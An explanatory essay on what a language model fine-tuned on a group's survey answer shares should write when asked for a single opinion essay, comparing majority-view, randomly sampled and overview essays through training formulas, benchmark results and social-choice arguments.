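# What a model fine-tuned on a group's opinions should write when asked for one essay

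## What training on a group's answers teaches, and what it leaves open about essays

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, or token, given the text so far. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, and some researchers now do this with opinion surveys. They want a model that gives each answer to a multiple-choice question as often as some population does, such as American Democrats or the residents of Japan. Social scientists hope to use such models to test a questionnaire before paying for a real survey, or as synthetic respondents whose answers replace people's. Other researchers want chatbots whose opinions lean less toward one part of the public.

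A group's answer distribution is the share of its members who give each answer to a question. Fitting a model to this distribution is fairly routine engineering, with known formulas and published error figures. But it does not settle what the model should write when someone asks for one opinion essay, because there are several defensible ways to turn a set of percentages into a single text.

### One group, three essays

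Suppose 60% of a group favour school uniforms and 40% oppose them. A model fits this group perfectly, and a user asks it for a short opinion essay on whether schools should require uniforms.

A *modal essay* argues for the group's most common view. Here it argues that uniforms spare poorer pupils the daily comparison of clothes and give families one less thing to quarrel about in the morning. If the model were asked for a hundred essays, all of them would favour uniforms.

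A *sampled essay* argues one view, drawn with a probability equal to that view's share in the group. About six requests in ten produce an essay in favour of uniforms. The other four produce one arguing, with equal conviction, that uniforms cost families money and teach children to conform. Someone who reads a single essay sees only one side, and only someone who collects many can see the 60/40 split.

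An *overview essay* sets out the range of positions in the group. It explains that members disagree, gives each side's reasons, and may include the fact that supporters outnumber opponents three to two. Unlike the modal and sampled essays, it takes no stance on the question.

### How the training works

A training item looks like a line from a questionnaire. It contains the question, the options with letters in front of them, usually a description of the group, and then the word "Answer" followed by a colon. For the uniforms item, A might stand for "require uniforms" and B for "do not require them". Given this text, the model computes a score for every token that could come next. Researchers pick out the scores of the option letters, $z_A$ and $z_B$, and turn them into probabilities that add up to one:

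$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Ordinary training on multiple-choice questions would name one letter as correct. Here the target is the whole answer distribution, $p_A = 0.6$ and $p_B = 0.4$, which practitioners call a soft target. A loss function then measures how far the model's probabilities lie from the target. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, used the cross-entropy:

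$$L = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

For a fixed target, the cross-entropy is smallest when $q$ equals $p$, so a model that minimises it reproduces the group's shares. Other researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log (p_i / q_i)$. It equals the cross-entropy minus a constant that depends only on the group's shares, so minimising it trains the model in the same way. It is more convenient only in that a perfect fit scores zero.

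Suppose the model starts with 0.90 on A and 0.10 on B. With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.9 + 0.4 ln 0.1), or about 0.98. The lowest possible value on a 60/40 item is about 0.67, so the divergence is 0.31. The slope of the loss with respect to each letter's score is $q_i - p_i$, which gives +0.3 for A and −0.3 for B. A step of size one against that slope lowers A's score by 0.3 and raises B's by the same amount. The probabilities move to about 0.83 and 0.17, and the divergence falls to 0.15. (A real optimiser adjusts the model's weights, which changes the scores indirectly and for many questions at once.) The slope reaches zero at 0.60 and 0.40, so this item no longer changes the scores.

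If "A" were the only correct answer, the same starting point would give a slope of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 for A. Training would push the probability of A toward 1, away from the share of the group that chose A.

### How close the fit comes

The largest American dataset of this kind is SubPOP, introduced in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025). It contains 3,362 questions from two long-running surveys. The 3,229 training questions come from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, and the 133 test questions come from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The dataset covers 22 US subpopulations, defined by traits such as region, income, party and religion. Each prompt identifies the group through an earlier question with its answer filled in, such as one about where the respondent lives.

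Suh and colleagues measured error by the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move, and how far along the ordered options, to turn the model's shares into the group's. If most people chose "somewhat likely", a model that puts too much weight on "very likely" is therefore penalized less than one that favours "very unlikely". They tested on OpinionQA, a benchmark of about 500 contested Pew questions that they had kept out of training. The distance for Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, fell from 0.173 to 0.106. Giving every option an equal share scores 0.178, so the untrained model was hardly better than a guess made with no knowledge of the group. A fresh random draw from the human respondents scores 0.031, which is about the best result one can reasonably expect from any method. Training closed a little under half of the gap between the untrained model's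 score and that one, and the improvement was fairly even across the 22 groups, ranging from 38% to 54% of the gap. On the General Social Survey questions, the distance fell from 0.206 to 0.121. A much larger model, Llama-3-70B, did better on OpinionQA both before and after training, at 0.138 and 0.094.

These figures are for base models, which have learned only to continue text. The same paper also tested the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which had been trained further as an assistant. It began at 0.308, far worse than the equal-shares guess, because it put very high probability on one letter. After fine-tuning, it reached 0.109 on OpinionQA, nearly level with the base model, but it stayed clearly behind on the General Social Survey.

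Suh and colleagues compared three ways to train Llama-2-7B on a group's answers. In one, they trained it on the most common answer to each question; in another, on many copies of each question with the answers in the group's proportions; and in the third, on the share of the group that gave each answer.

| Training target | Distance on OpinionQA | Distance on General Social Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
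| Most common answer only | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| 50 copies, answers in proportion | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| 100 copies, answers in proportion | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| The shares themselves | 0.106 | 0.121 |

The formula predicts the near-tie between copies and shares, because sixty copies of the uniforms item with the answer A and forty with the answer B have the same average loss as the soft target. Copies only add rounding error and require more computation. Training on the most common answer did worst by a wide margin, and on OpinionQA it barely improved on the untrained model's 0.173.

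That row measures distance from the full shares, so a model that learns to put everything on A must do badly whenever a group is divided. The comparison shows that anyone who wants answer letters in the right proportions should train on those proportions. It included no essays, so it is not evidence against the modal essay.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, applied the same kind of loss to whole countries. They used World Values Survey data from 65 countries and began their prompts with "How would someone from [country] answer the following question". They trained seven models on 150 questions and 46 countries and tested them on countries and questions outside that set. Their score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence, and runs from 0 to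 1, with 1 for identical distributions. Training raised the average score of Llama3-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model, from 0.613 to 0.823.

The scores behind that average differed widely depending on what was new to the trained model. It scored 0.88 to 0.89 on familiar questions about new countries, but stayed near 0.78 on new questions. In a control test, Cao and colleagues put a randomly chosen country's name into the prompt, and the trained model still scored 0.786 against the right country's answers. So most of the gain came from learning what survey answers look like in general, and a smaller part from learning how particular countries differ. The models' predictions also varied less from country to country than people's answers do.

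By 2026 this method had become the standard baseline. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, call it token-level fine-tuning and criticize it for mostly reproducing the shares in its training sample, errors included. Their method adds a second phase, in which the model learns how the shares change when one background trait changes, for instance from rural to urban. In their tests on five surveys, with a small sample of real answers for each question, the sample's average error against the true distribution was 0.135. Token-level fine-tuning of the model Qwen3-4B reduced the error to 0.121, and the new method reduced it to 0.106. These figures are on a different scale from the SubPOP distances. The new method is more accurate, but its output is still one option label. Much of the related work has the same limit, although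 some researchers train on whole questionnaires from individual people, and others have used the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly to rewrite a model's own preferences.

### Why a perfect fit leaves the essay open

The loss depends on the model's probabilities at one position, directly after "Answer:", in a text that lists the options. An essay has a different starting text, with no options in it, and runs to hundreds of tokens. Its probability is a long product:

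$$P(\text{essay} \mid \text{request}) = \prod_t P(w_t \mid \text{request}, w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$. None of these factors occurs in the loss.

Three models could all put 0.60 on A and 0.40 on B for the uniforms item, yet write different essays on every request: one writes a modal essay, another a sampled essay, and the third an overview. All three have a cross-entropy of 0.67, the lowest possible. More multiple-choice data on the group would not separate them, because they give the same probabilities on multiple-choice items. A perfect fit to the group's answers is therefore not a reason to prefer one kind of essay over the others.

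Training a model on letters will also change its essays somehow, because the same weights produce both. One could say that whatever essays result are what the training taught, but that doesn't establish what the model should write. The essays also depend on the model's earlier training, its size and the optimiser settings, and an experimenter who finds a hundred essays in favour of uniforms still has to decide whether that counts as success. Cao and colleagues describe their models as fit only for predicting answer distributions, and they decline to claim that the training makes a model less biased or better aligned in general use.

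A model that fits the group's answers perfectly, giving A a probability of 0.60, need not argue for uniforms in 60% of its essays. It answers A 60% of the time only if the user draws letters at random according to its probabilities. A user who always takes the most probable letter gets A every time from the same model. Cao and colleagues do this in one of their tests, where they compare the top option with each country's majority answer. Survey researchers often draw no letter at all and instead use 0.60 and 0.40 as a forecast for the whole group.

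The numbers can be used in three ways, and each suggests a different essay. Drawing a letter corresponds to the sampled essay, taking the top letter to the modal essay, and reading off the shares to an overview that reports them. The wording of the training prompts doesn't settle which essay to write. "Someone from Andorra" suggests one person, but its training target is a table of national percentages.

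Training on a group's answers may not change the model's prose at all. Jo found no discernible difference in free-form answers, including answers about the death penalty and universal healthcare. However, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models toward one side only and found, in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, that free-form answers did move to that side.

### Three kinds of pluralism and the essay they omit

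The usual vocabulary for such choices comes from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a proposed roadmap for building AI systems that serve people who disagree. It distinguishes three things a pluralistic model might do.

*Overton pluralism* means covering all the reasonable answers to a question in a single response. The name comes from the "Overton window", political scientists' term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive though inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The overview essay fits this definition when a group splits 60% to 40%, because it presents both positions and both are plainly inside the window. The essay doesn't have to state those shares to qualify, but Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer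 has, as one remedy for false balance.

*Distributional pluralism* means that the model is as likely to give any particular response as the population is. SubPOP and the World Values Survey experiments pursue this aim for multiple-choice answers, and the counterpart in prose is the sampled essay. But nobody knows how often members of the group would write any given essay, and Sorensen and colleagues concede that for many open-ended requests there may be no frequency data. The 60% and 40% used to sample essays therefore have to come from the multiple-choice item. Essays sampled this way can reproduce the group's stances in proportion, but they may not match its reasons, tone or strength of feeling. Sorensen and colleagues also thought it unclear how well training on survey data would carry over to new questions and domains.

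*Steerable pluralism* means following a perspective that the request names. Asked to write as a parent who opposes uniforms, a steerable model argues against them. This request picks the side, so the group's shares play no part. A request that names only the group doesn't pick a side, because the group is split 60/40. Sorensen and colleagues write that disagreement may remain when a model takes on a population's perspective, and they point to an Overton window as one way to handle it.

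The modal essay does not fit this scheme. It argues one of two reasonable positions, whereas Overton pluralism is defined in contrast to picking just one answer. It favours uniforms every time, while the group does so in only 60% of cases, so it fails the distributional test. It is not an example of steerable pluralism either, because nobody asked for the supporters' perspective in particular. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, still sorts the field by the same three aims, and it warns that optimising for one broadly acceptable response differs from representing the range and prevalence of people's preferences.

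People still train models to argue a group's most common view. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) rewrote Pew questions as conversational queries and produced replies that each argue for one option without hedging. For each of 13 demographic groups, they trained models to prefer the reply that argues the group's most common answer over replies that argue any other. They scored each model by how often its preferred stance on new questions was the one that most of the group's respondents had chosen. This procedure, applied to the uniforms group, would teach a model to write a short version of the modal essay. Zhao and colleagues call it steerable alignment because each model takes on the views of one specified group. They say they don't claim to reproduce the spread of opinion within the group, since they have in mind a chat assistant that takes one stance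 per conversation.

Their label stretches the term, because "the views of the group" are not a single perspective that a model could follow. The scheme also leaves out the modal essay, but that is weak evidence against writing one. Sorensen and colleagues were listing ways of being pluralistic, so they were unlikely to include an essay that gives only the majority's view, even if it would be a good answer to someone who asked for one essay.

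## The case for writing the group's most common view

Defenders of the modal essay argue that a person who asks for one opinion essay wants one opinion, and that an even-handed review of both sides answers a different request. The model then has to take a side, and it has a reason to argue for uniforms, since 60% of members would recognise that essay as their own view, while only 40% would recognise an essay against them. Human organisations work this way. If a parents' association has voted 60 to 40 for uniforms and a newspaper asks for its opinion, the association sends a case for uniforms rather than the view of a randomly chosen member.

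Many researchers use the most common answer to represent a group, often without arguing for that choice. Zhao and colleagues used each group's most common answer as the training target, and Cao and colleagues used majority answers in one test. Researchers who collect human judgments of texts have often treated the majority's label as correct and discarded the rest. Even Wu and Bodhwani, who want models to represent disagreement, accept that merging people's judgments into a single response can be useful when a system must choose an action. A request for one essay arguably forces such a choice.

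### The score that favours the majority

Suppose a randomly chosen member of the group judges an essay, scoring it 1 if it matches their view and 0 if it doesn't. The average score is the essay's expected agreement. A modal essay always favours uniforms, as 60% of members do, so its expected agreement is 0.60. A sampled essay favours uniforms with probability 0.6, and the member agrees with probability 0.6, which contributes 0.36. It opposes uniforms with probability 0.4, and the member agrees with probability 0.4, which adds 0.16 for a total of 0.52.

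The same holds for any number of options. Let $p_i$ be the share of the group that holds view $i$, let $q_i$ be the probability that the model argues it, and let $p_{\max}$ be the largest share. Then

$$\sum_i q_i p_i \;\le\; \sum_i q_i\, p_{\max} \;=\; p_{\max}$$

because no share exceeds the largest one and the $q_i$ add up to one. The modal essay scores exactly $p_{\max}$, so no mixture of essays can beat it. With two options and a majority of size $p$, its lead over the sampled essay is $(1-p)(2p-1)$. That is 0.08 for the uniforms group. The lead peaks at 0.125 when a group splits 75 to 25, and it disappears when the group is evenly split or unanimous. Psychologists see the same gap in guessing tasks: people who have to predict an event that happens 60% of the time often predict it on 60% of trials, and are right 52% of the time, when predicting it every time would make them right on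 60%.

Political theorists have a version of this result for committees. In *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, Taylor (1969) proved Douglas Rae's claim that simple majority rule is the only threshold for passing a motion that minimises a typical member's chance of ending up on the losing side. The proof assumes that members vote independently and don't know what they will want in future.

How much people care also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that the argument gives every voter an equal stake, and that when stakes differ, weighting each vote in proportion to the voter's stake maximizes total satisfaction. If opponents of uniforms care more than one and a half times as much as supporters, an essay against uniforms satisfies the group more. A survey letter records which side a person chose but usually not how much they care, so a model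 can't learn from the letters whether opponents care that much more.

Another classic argument for majority rule gives only limited support to the modal essay. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, only majority rule gives a result for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds in the right direction when someone changes their vote. But May compared only rules that return one fixed decision for a given set of votes. This excludes a random draw, which also treats voters and options alike.

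### Mode, median and consensus

With two options, the most common view is also the majority view, but with more options it may not be. Suppose the questionnaire offers five policies, ordered from strictest to loosest, and members also mark every policy they would accept.

| Policy | First choice | Could live with it |
|---|---|---|
| Full uniform in every school | 30% | 40% |
| Plain colours in every school | 10% | 85% |
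| Each school decides | 25% | 70% |
| Each pupil decides | 20% | 60% |
| No uniforms in any school | 15% | 35% |

The mode is the full uniform, which 30% of members want most. The median is the view of the member in the middle when everyone lines up from strictest to loosest. 40% want something stricter than "each school decides" and 35% want something looser, so the middle member wants each school to decide. If the members negotiated a consensus, they would probably settle on plain colours, which few members would choose first but 85% could accept.

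An essay for the full uniform still has higher expected agreement than a sampled essay, 0.30 compared with about 0.23. But if the score counts whether the reader would find the essay's proposal acceptable, an essay for plain colours gets 0.85 and the modal essay, for the full uniform, gets only 0.40. The proof above shows that, on either score, some single essay always does at least as well as a random mixture. That essay is guaranteed to be the modal one only if agreement means matching the reader's first choice.

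There is also a case for the median policy, which beats every other in a head-to-head vote if people like a policy less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed this in 1948. In the table, "each school decides" would beat the full uniform by at least 60 to 40.

In practice, the training data limits the choice. Ordinary survey results give only the share of people who picked each option first. That is enough to find the mode, and the median if the options have a natural order, but not the consensus, which depends on what people would accept as second best.

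### Models that write one text for a group

Researchers at DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, went after this missing information by asking people directly. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, recruited 3,211 people in the UK and sorted them into 746 small groups. Participants typed their opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, then used a group's opinions to draft 16 candidate statements. A second model, trained on earlier participants' ratings, predicted how strongly each member would agree with each draft. A formula from welfare economics merged the predictions into one number, and the draft with the highest number won:

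$$W_\alpha = \Bigl(\tfrac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \cdots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\Bigr)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $u_1$ to $u_n$ are the predicted agreement scores of the group's $n$ members. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula is a plain average, and as $\alpha$ grows the least satisfied member counts for more, until only that member counts. In a group of five where three favour uniforms, a one-sided draft might get ratings of 7, 7, 7, 2 and 2 out of 7, and a milder one 5, 5, 5, 4 and 4. The one-sided draft has the higher average, 5.0 to 4.6, but the milder draft has the higher minimum, 4 to 2. In theory, then, the choice of $\alpha$ decides whether the group's statement resembles a modal essay. But when Bakker and colleagues tried different values with real groups, they found no reliable difference in the ratings, and they note that statements chosen by the average already took minority views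 into account.

Participants preferred the best of the model's statements to the best-liked opinion from another member of their group in 65% of comparisons. Members started on different sides in about half the rounds. In 40.8% of those rounds, everyone at least mildly agreed with a statement the model wrote. The statements depended on whose opinions were in the prompt. When the researchers left out some members' opinions without telling them, those members' agreement was 0.47 points lower on the seven-point scale.

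Two years later, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reported tests of a system called the Habermas Machine with 5,734 people in the UK. The system replaces the welfare formula with a simulated election. It predicts how each member would rank the drafts and combines the rankings by the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting. Members then rank a few winning drafts themselves and criticise the favourite, and the system revises it. In 75 groups that also had a human mediator, members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. In one set of groups, the proportion in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% before the discussion to 38.6% afterwards. People who only read and rated one another's opinions did not move closer together.

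These experiments make it plausible that a divided group can endorse a single text. They are weaker evidence for writing the group's most common view, because both systems searched for wording that would win over the other side. Tessler and colleagues add that people may endorse a group statement because they think the process was fair, and that the statement need not express a single view. Some of these statements are therefore closer to an overview essay.

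One criticism of the Habermas Machine supports writing the modal essay. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the tests cannot show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the model found a framing acceptable enough to everyone. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related objection from the scholar Volpe, that Habermas never argued for steering deliberation toward consensus. A modal essay avoids this problem because six in ten members held its position before any model wrote anything. Developers are still building consensus systems, however. In *Habermolt* (2026), AI representatives propose and rank statements for their users, and the output is again one winning text.

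### Objections

An obvious objection is that an essay stating the most common view silences the 40% of the group who don't hold it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) raise a broader version of this concern in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They argue that societies survive by managing lasting disagreements, and they suspect that aligning AI to shared values may mean imposing one group's values on others.

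A defender can reply that an essay doesn't bind anyone, and that any essay with a stance leaves out someone else's. A good essay in favor of uniforms can also take opponents' reasons seriously. In the Habermas Machine's first drafts, minority opinions had a weight of 0.29, measured by how close the texts were in meaning, which matched minorities' average share of the groups (29%). After members criticized the drafts, the weight rose to 0.36.

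Even a rule designed to protect minorities can favour the majority's side. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object that the Schulze method lets a slight majority override everyone else, and they propose giving coalitions veto power in proportion to their size. Under their rule, 40% of the members can veto an essay if they all prefer more than 60% of the possible essays to it. Suppose 60% of members support uniforms and 40% oppose them, the possible essays divide the same way, and everyone prefers any essay on their own side to any on the other. Supporters can veto every essay against uniforms, because they need to prefer only more than 40% of the essays to it. Opponents can veto an essay in favour only if they all prefer more than a third of the favourable essays to it. The remaining essays all argue for uniforms, in terms that opponents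 find relatively easy to accept.

The reply is much weaker when the same people lose every time. Taylor's proof is about members who don't yet know which side they will be on, and many people know perfectly well. Someone in the 40% on ten separate questions would find her view in none of ten modal essays, but in about four of ten sampled ones. (Majority positions on linked questions can also contradict each other, which is a separate difficulty.)

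Another worry is that the essay will present a plurality view, one held by the largest share of members but well under half, as the whole group's view. In the five-policy example, an essay beginning "we believe every school should require a full uniform" would misreport 70% of the members. In a starker example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% rank x first, while the other 66% split evenly between y and z and all rank x last. Option x wins on first choices but would lose a head-to-head vote against either y or z.

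In simulations by Chooi and colleagues, a language model played 100 voters with different backgrounds and wrote 100 statements on each of six political topics. The researchers then used several voting rules to pick a statement from a sample of 20 statements, based on the preferences of 20 sampled voters. They scored each pick by how far it fell short of surviving every veto, with 0 as the best score. On abortion, the average score was 0.087 for the statement with the most first choices, 0.061 for a randomly chosen statement, and 0.011 for the Schulze winner. The statement with the most first choices did worse than a random one on all six topics. But with 20 statements to choose from, a few votes can be enough to win, so the result is much stronger evidence against choosing a view with a small plurality than against choosing one with a 60% majority.

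One could reply that counting first choices is reasonable when they are all anyone has collected, as is usual with survey data. That justifies calling the full uniform the most common view, but not writing "we believe". A careful defender would drop those words, or use the median when the options have an order. Bakker and colleagues similarly warned that someone could present their own system's statements as unanimous when they were not.

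The strongest objection to the modal essay is that it reduces variety. Every reader who asks gets the same side, and if many people publish what they get, public writing on the subject becomes less varied than the public's opinions. The expected-agreement score does not measure this effect because it is calculated for one essay at a time. A hundred essays in favour of uniforms average 0.60, the same score as a single one.

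Readers might then drift toward the majority, which would make the next survey more lopsided. In the Habermas Machine experiments, when groups began divided, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. But people who saw a larger proportion of majority-leaning statements were no more likely to move toward the majority, so Tessler and colleagues attribute the drift to the statements' content rather than to repeated exposure.

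Defenders can point out that essays taking the same stance can still differ, since one might argue from cost and another from bullying. A consensus text may leave less room for this variety. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that a system seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce short, bland statements that say little. But essays that give different reasons for the same stance still leave out the opposing view. This omission hardly matters for a pupil who needs one essay to start a class debate. However, if a thousand parents used the same model to write to a public consultation, officials would read a thousand letters in favour of uniforms from a group in which 40% oppose them.

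## The case for writing one member's view, drawn at random

If the model had drawn a side separately for each of those thousand parents, officials would have read about 600 letters for uniforms and 400 against. Defenders of the sampled essay want this result. A model that answers "require uniforms" 60% of the time has learned how common that opinion is, and they see no reason why its essays shouldn't follow the same frequency as its short answers. Each essay still takes one side without hedging, as most people do when they write to a newspaper.

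Drawing one member's view at random is distributional pluralism applied to essays. One can score a batch of essays by its total variation distance from the group, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each view's share of the essays and its share of the group. For a group split 60/40, a batch of modal essays scores (|1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4|)/2 = 0.4, and a large batch of sampled essays scores close to 0. The modal essay has higher expected agreement, 0.60 to 0.52, but that score applies to one reader with one essay, and people who want sampled essays usually plan to collect many.

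Sorensen and colleagues call this kind of match crucial wherever a model simulates a population, for instance to pilot a survey. Researchers were using models to simulate populations before they began fine-tuning them on answer shares. In experiments published in 2023, political and computer scientists gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, thousands of first-person backstories, each built from the record of a real participant in an American survey. The model then answered in that person's place, a practice called silicon sampling. In one test, it listed four words to describe Republicans or Democrats, and 2,873 people judged a mix of its lists and human ones. They judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the model's to be written by humans. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compares silicon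 sampling by models with and without assistant training.

Modal essays are nearly useless for this work. A researcher who wants to know how often opponents of uniforms mention cost needs essays by opponents, and if most of the group favors uniforms, a hundred modal essays will include none.

### Draw first, then write

The procedure has two steps. A computer generates a random number between 0 and 1, and if the number is below 0.6 the author is a supporter, otherwise an opponent. The model then receives that side as an instruction and writes the whole essay for it. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, put the same idea in a formula:

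$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_b p(b \mid x)\, p(y \mid b, x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $b$ is a belief, such as "schools should require uniforms", and $y$ is the text. The share of the group that holds each belief enters only through $p(b \mid x)$. How well the essay argues for $b$, and whether it does so throughout, depends on $p(y \mid b, x)$.

Yao and colleagues trained the model to do both steps itself, first writing a marker for a belief and then a reply that expresses it. One part of their loss pulls the marker's probabilities toward a country's answer shares. The other trains the model to prefer replies that express the chosen belief over replies that express a different one. They compared this with direct preference optimization, a common method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies and ignores the beliefs behind the preferences. On American data, the common method left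 Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, at a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.352 from the public's shares, and the two-step method reduced that to 0.068. The model was less reliable at expressing a drawn opinion than at drawing one. A judge model found the drawn opinion in only 58% of the replies, compared with 47% under the common method. Both models in the study were small even for 2024, so it doesn't show whether stronger ones can do this in prose.

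Without a separate draw, the first sentence that takes a side usually settles the stance, because the model conditions every later word on what it has already written. But the essay can still change sides later. In an extreme case, a model might pick a side afresh for each of five paragraphs, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. All five paragraphs would then agree with probability 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵, or about 9%. The other 91% of essays would change sides at least once, even though 60% of all paragraphs would favour uniforms, just as 60% of the group does. Even a 5% chance of switching at each of the four paragraph breaks would make nearly one essay in five inconsistent. Drawing the stance first removes the need for the model to choose a side as it writes, and a random number generator produces a 60/40 split more reliably than a language model's choice of opening sentence does.

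A model can draw just a stance, which requires only the survey shares, or a whole person, with an age, an income and children at a particular school. Drawing a person also supplies reasons and a tone, and lets the same author write on several questions, though separate answer shares may not be enough to make that author coherent. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method between these two. It learns a small set of weighted viewpoints such that, for any two replies, the total weight of the viewpoints favoring one reply matches the fraction of people who prefer it. In what the paper calls distributional mode, the system picks a viewpoint at random according to its weight and returns the reply of a model trained on it.

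How often each view is drawn matters as much as the variety of views. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, generating many distinct personas does not show how common each one is. A designer who writes three supporting personas and three opposing ones, then picks among them evenly, will get a 50/50 split however the group is divided.

### Ballots from a hat

Defenders also argue that the draw is fair because every member has the same chance of having their view voiced. Each view's chance of being chosen therefore equals the share of members who hold it. Even someone in the minority on every question is sometimes heard.

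Voting theorists call this rule the random ballot or random dictatorship. It draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, considered every rule that takes the voters' rankings and returns a probability for each option. He proved that if no voter can ever gain by misreporting their ranking, the rule must be a random mixture of simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one voter's ranking or confines the result to a fixed pair of options. If there are also at least three options, and the rule never picks an option that everyone ranks below some other one, then it must select a voter by chance and adopt that voter's favourite. If all voters must also have an equal chance of being selected, the only such rule is the random ballot.

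The five-policy example from the previous section shows why misreporting could matter. The full uniform leads with 30%, "each school decides" has 25%, and "each pupil decides" has 20%. If 6% of the group want pupils to decide but say they want schools to decide, "each school decides" rises to 31% and the modal essay changes. Under the random ballot, the same misreporting only shifts six percentage points of probability from their favourite policy to one they like less. Misreporting could become a practical concern if organised groups learn that their survey answers will shape a popular chatbot's essays.

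The theorem supports the sampled essay less than its defenders might hope. With only two options, as in the plain uniforms question, majority rule is equally safe against misreporting, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the random ballot. It also assumes that voters rank the options without ties. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) reports that once voters may be indifferent between options, no extension of the random ballot is both efficient and safe from manipulation. Gibbard himself listed the random ballot among his "unattractive" examples and judged all such mixtures "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions".

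However, that verdict is about decisions, and an essay doesn't decide anything for the group. If a school board drew a ballot from a hat, 40% of the time the whole school would have to live with a policy that most families oppose. A model that writes an essay from one member's view can draw again for another essay tomorrow. The legal scholar Akhil Reed Amar used similar reasoning in 1984, when he proposed filling a legislature by drawing one ballot in each district. He reasoned that the luck of single draws would largely even out across the chamber.

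AI researchers have recently taken up the proportional idea for its own sake. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start from a group that is almost evenly split. When standard training on human feedback simply maximises the learned reward, the model always answers with the view of the side that is slightly ahead, and a tiny shift in opinion flips every answer. They propose as an axiom that each option's probability should be at least some positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first. The random ballot satisfies this perfectly. No rule can satisfy it and also always choose an option that beats every other in head-to-head votes, because the remaining options would then have zero probability.

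Kim and colleagues therefore offer a dial between the two. For a choice between two options with shares $u_1$ and $u_2$, it gives option $i$ a probability proportional to $u_i e^{\beta u_i}$. At $\beta = 0$ the uniforms group gets 60% favourable essays, at $\beta = 5$ about 80%, and as $\beta$ grows further the sampled essay turns into the modal one. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, standard training beat a randomly chosen film in 78% of comparisons but left some viewers' favourites with no chance of being recommended. The most proportional setting won only 60%, and gave even the worst-served group about half of its share. (The random ballot itself can't be learned from such pairwise comparisons, since different populations can produce identical ones. Surveys that record first choices avoid this problem.)

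Some arguments for choosing answers by lottery don't support writing a randomly drawn member's view. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends a lottery that no other mix of answers can beat on average in head-to-head votes. When one option beats all the others, this lottery always picks it, so every essay for the uniforms group would favour uniforms.

The random ballot also ignores how much people care, which is harder to defend. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that its total benefit to the group can be any number of times smaller than the best possible. The worst case is when a large majority has a faint preference and a few people have an intense one in the other direction, such as parents whose children's skin reacts to the uniform's fabric. This pattern did not arise in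 their data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies, and the loss was limited. The modal essay also ignores how much people care, and it would never mention the children's skin reactions.

### Repairing the draw

A parent who asks for an essay on Monday and another on Thursday has a 48% chance of getting opposite opinions (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). This looks like a malfunction to someone who thinks of the chatbot as one adviser. The usual fix is to draw once and keep the result. The system can store a persona for the length of a conversation, or compute the draw from a fixed seed, a starting number that makes a random number generator produce the same sequence each time. With one seed per user, the parent's two essays take the same side, and about 60% of users still get a supporter's view.

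Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, in their model, drawing one person to settle every query has the same expected effect on everybody's welfare as drawing a new person for each. But the risk differs. With a single draw for all users, the entire public would get the same side, and 40% of the time it would be the minority's. Drawing once per user avoids that risk and still gives each user the same author throughout, although that user may never read the other side.

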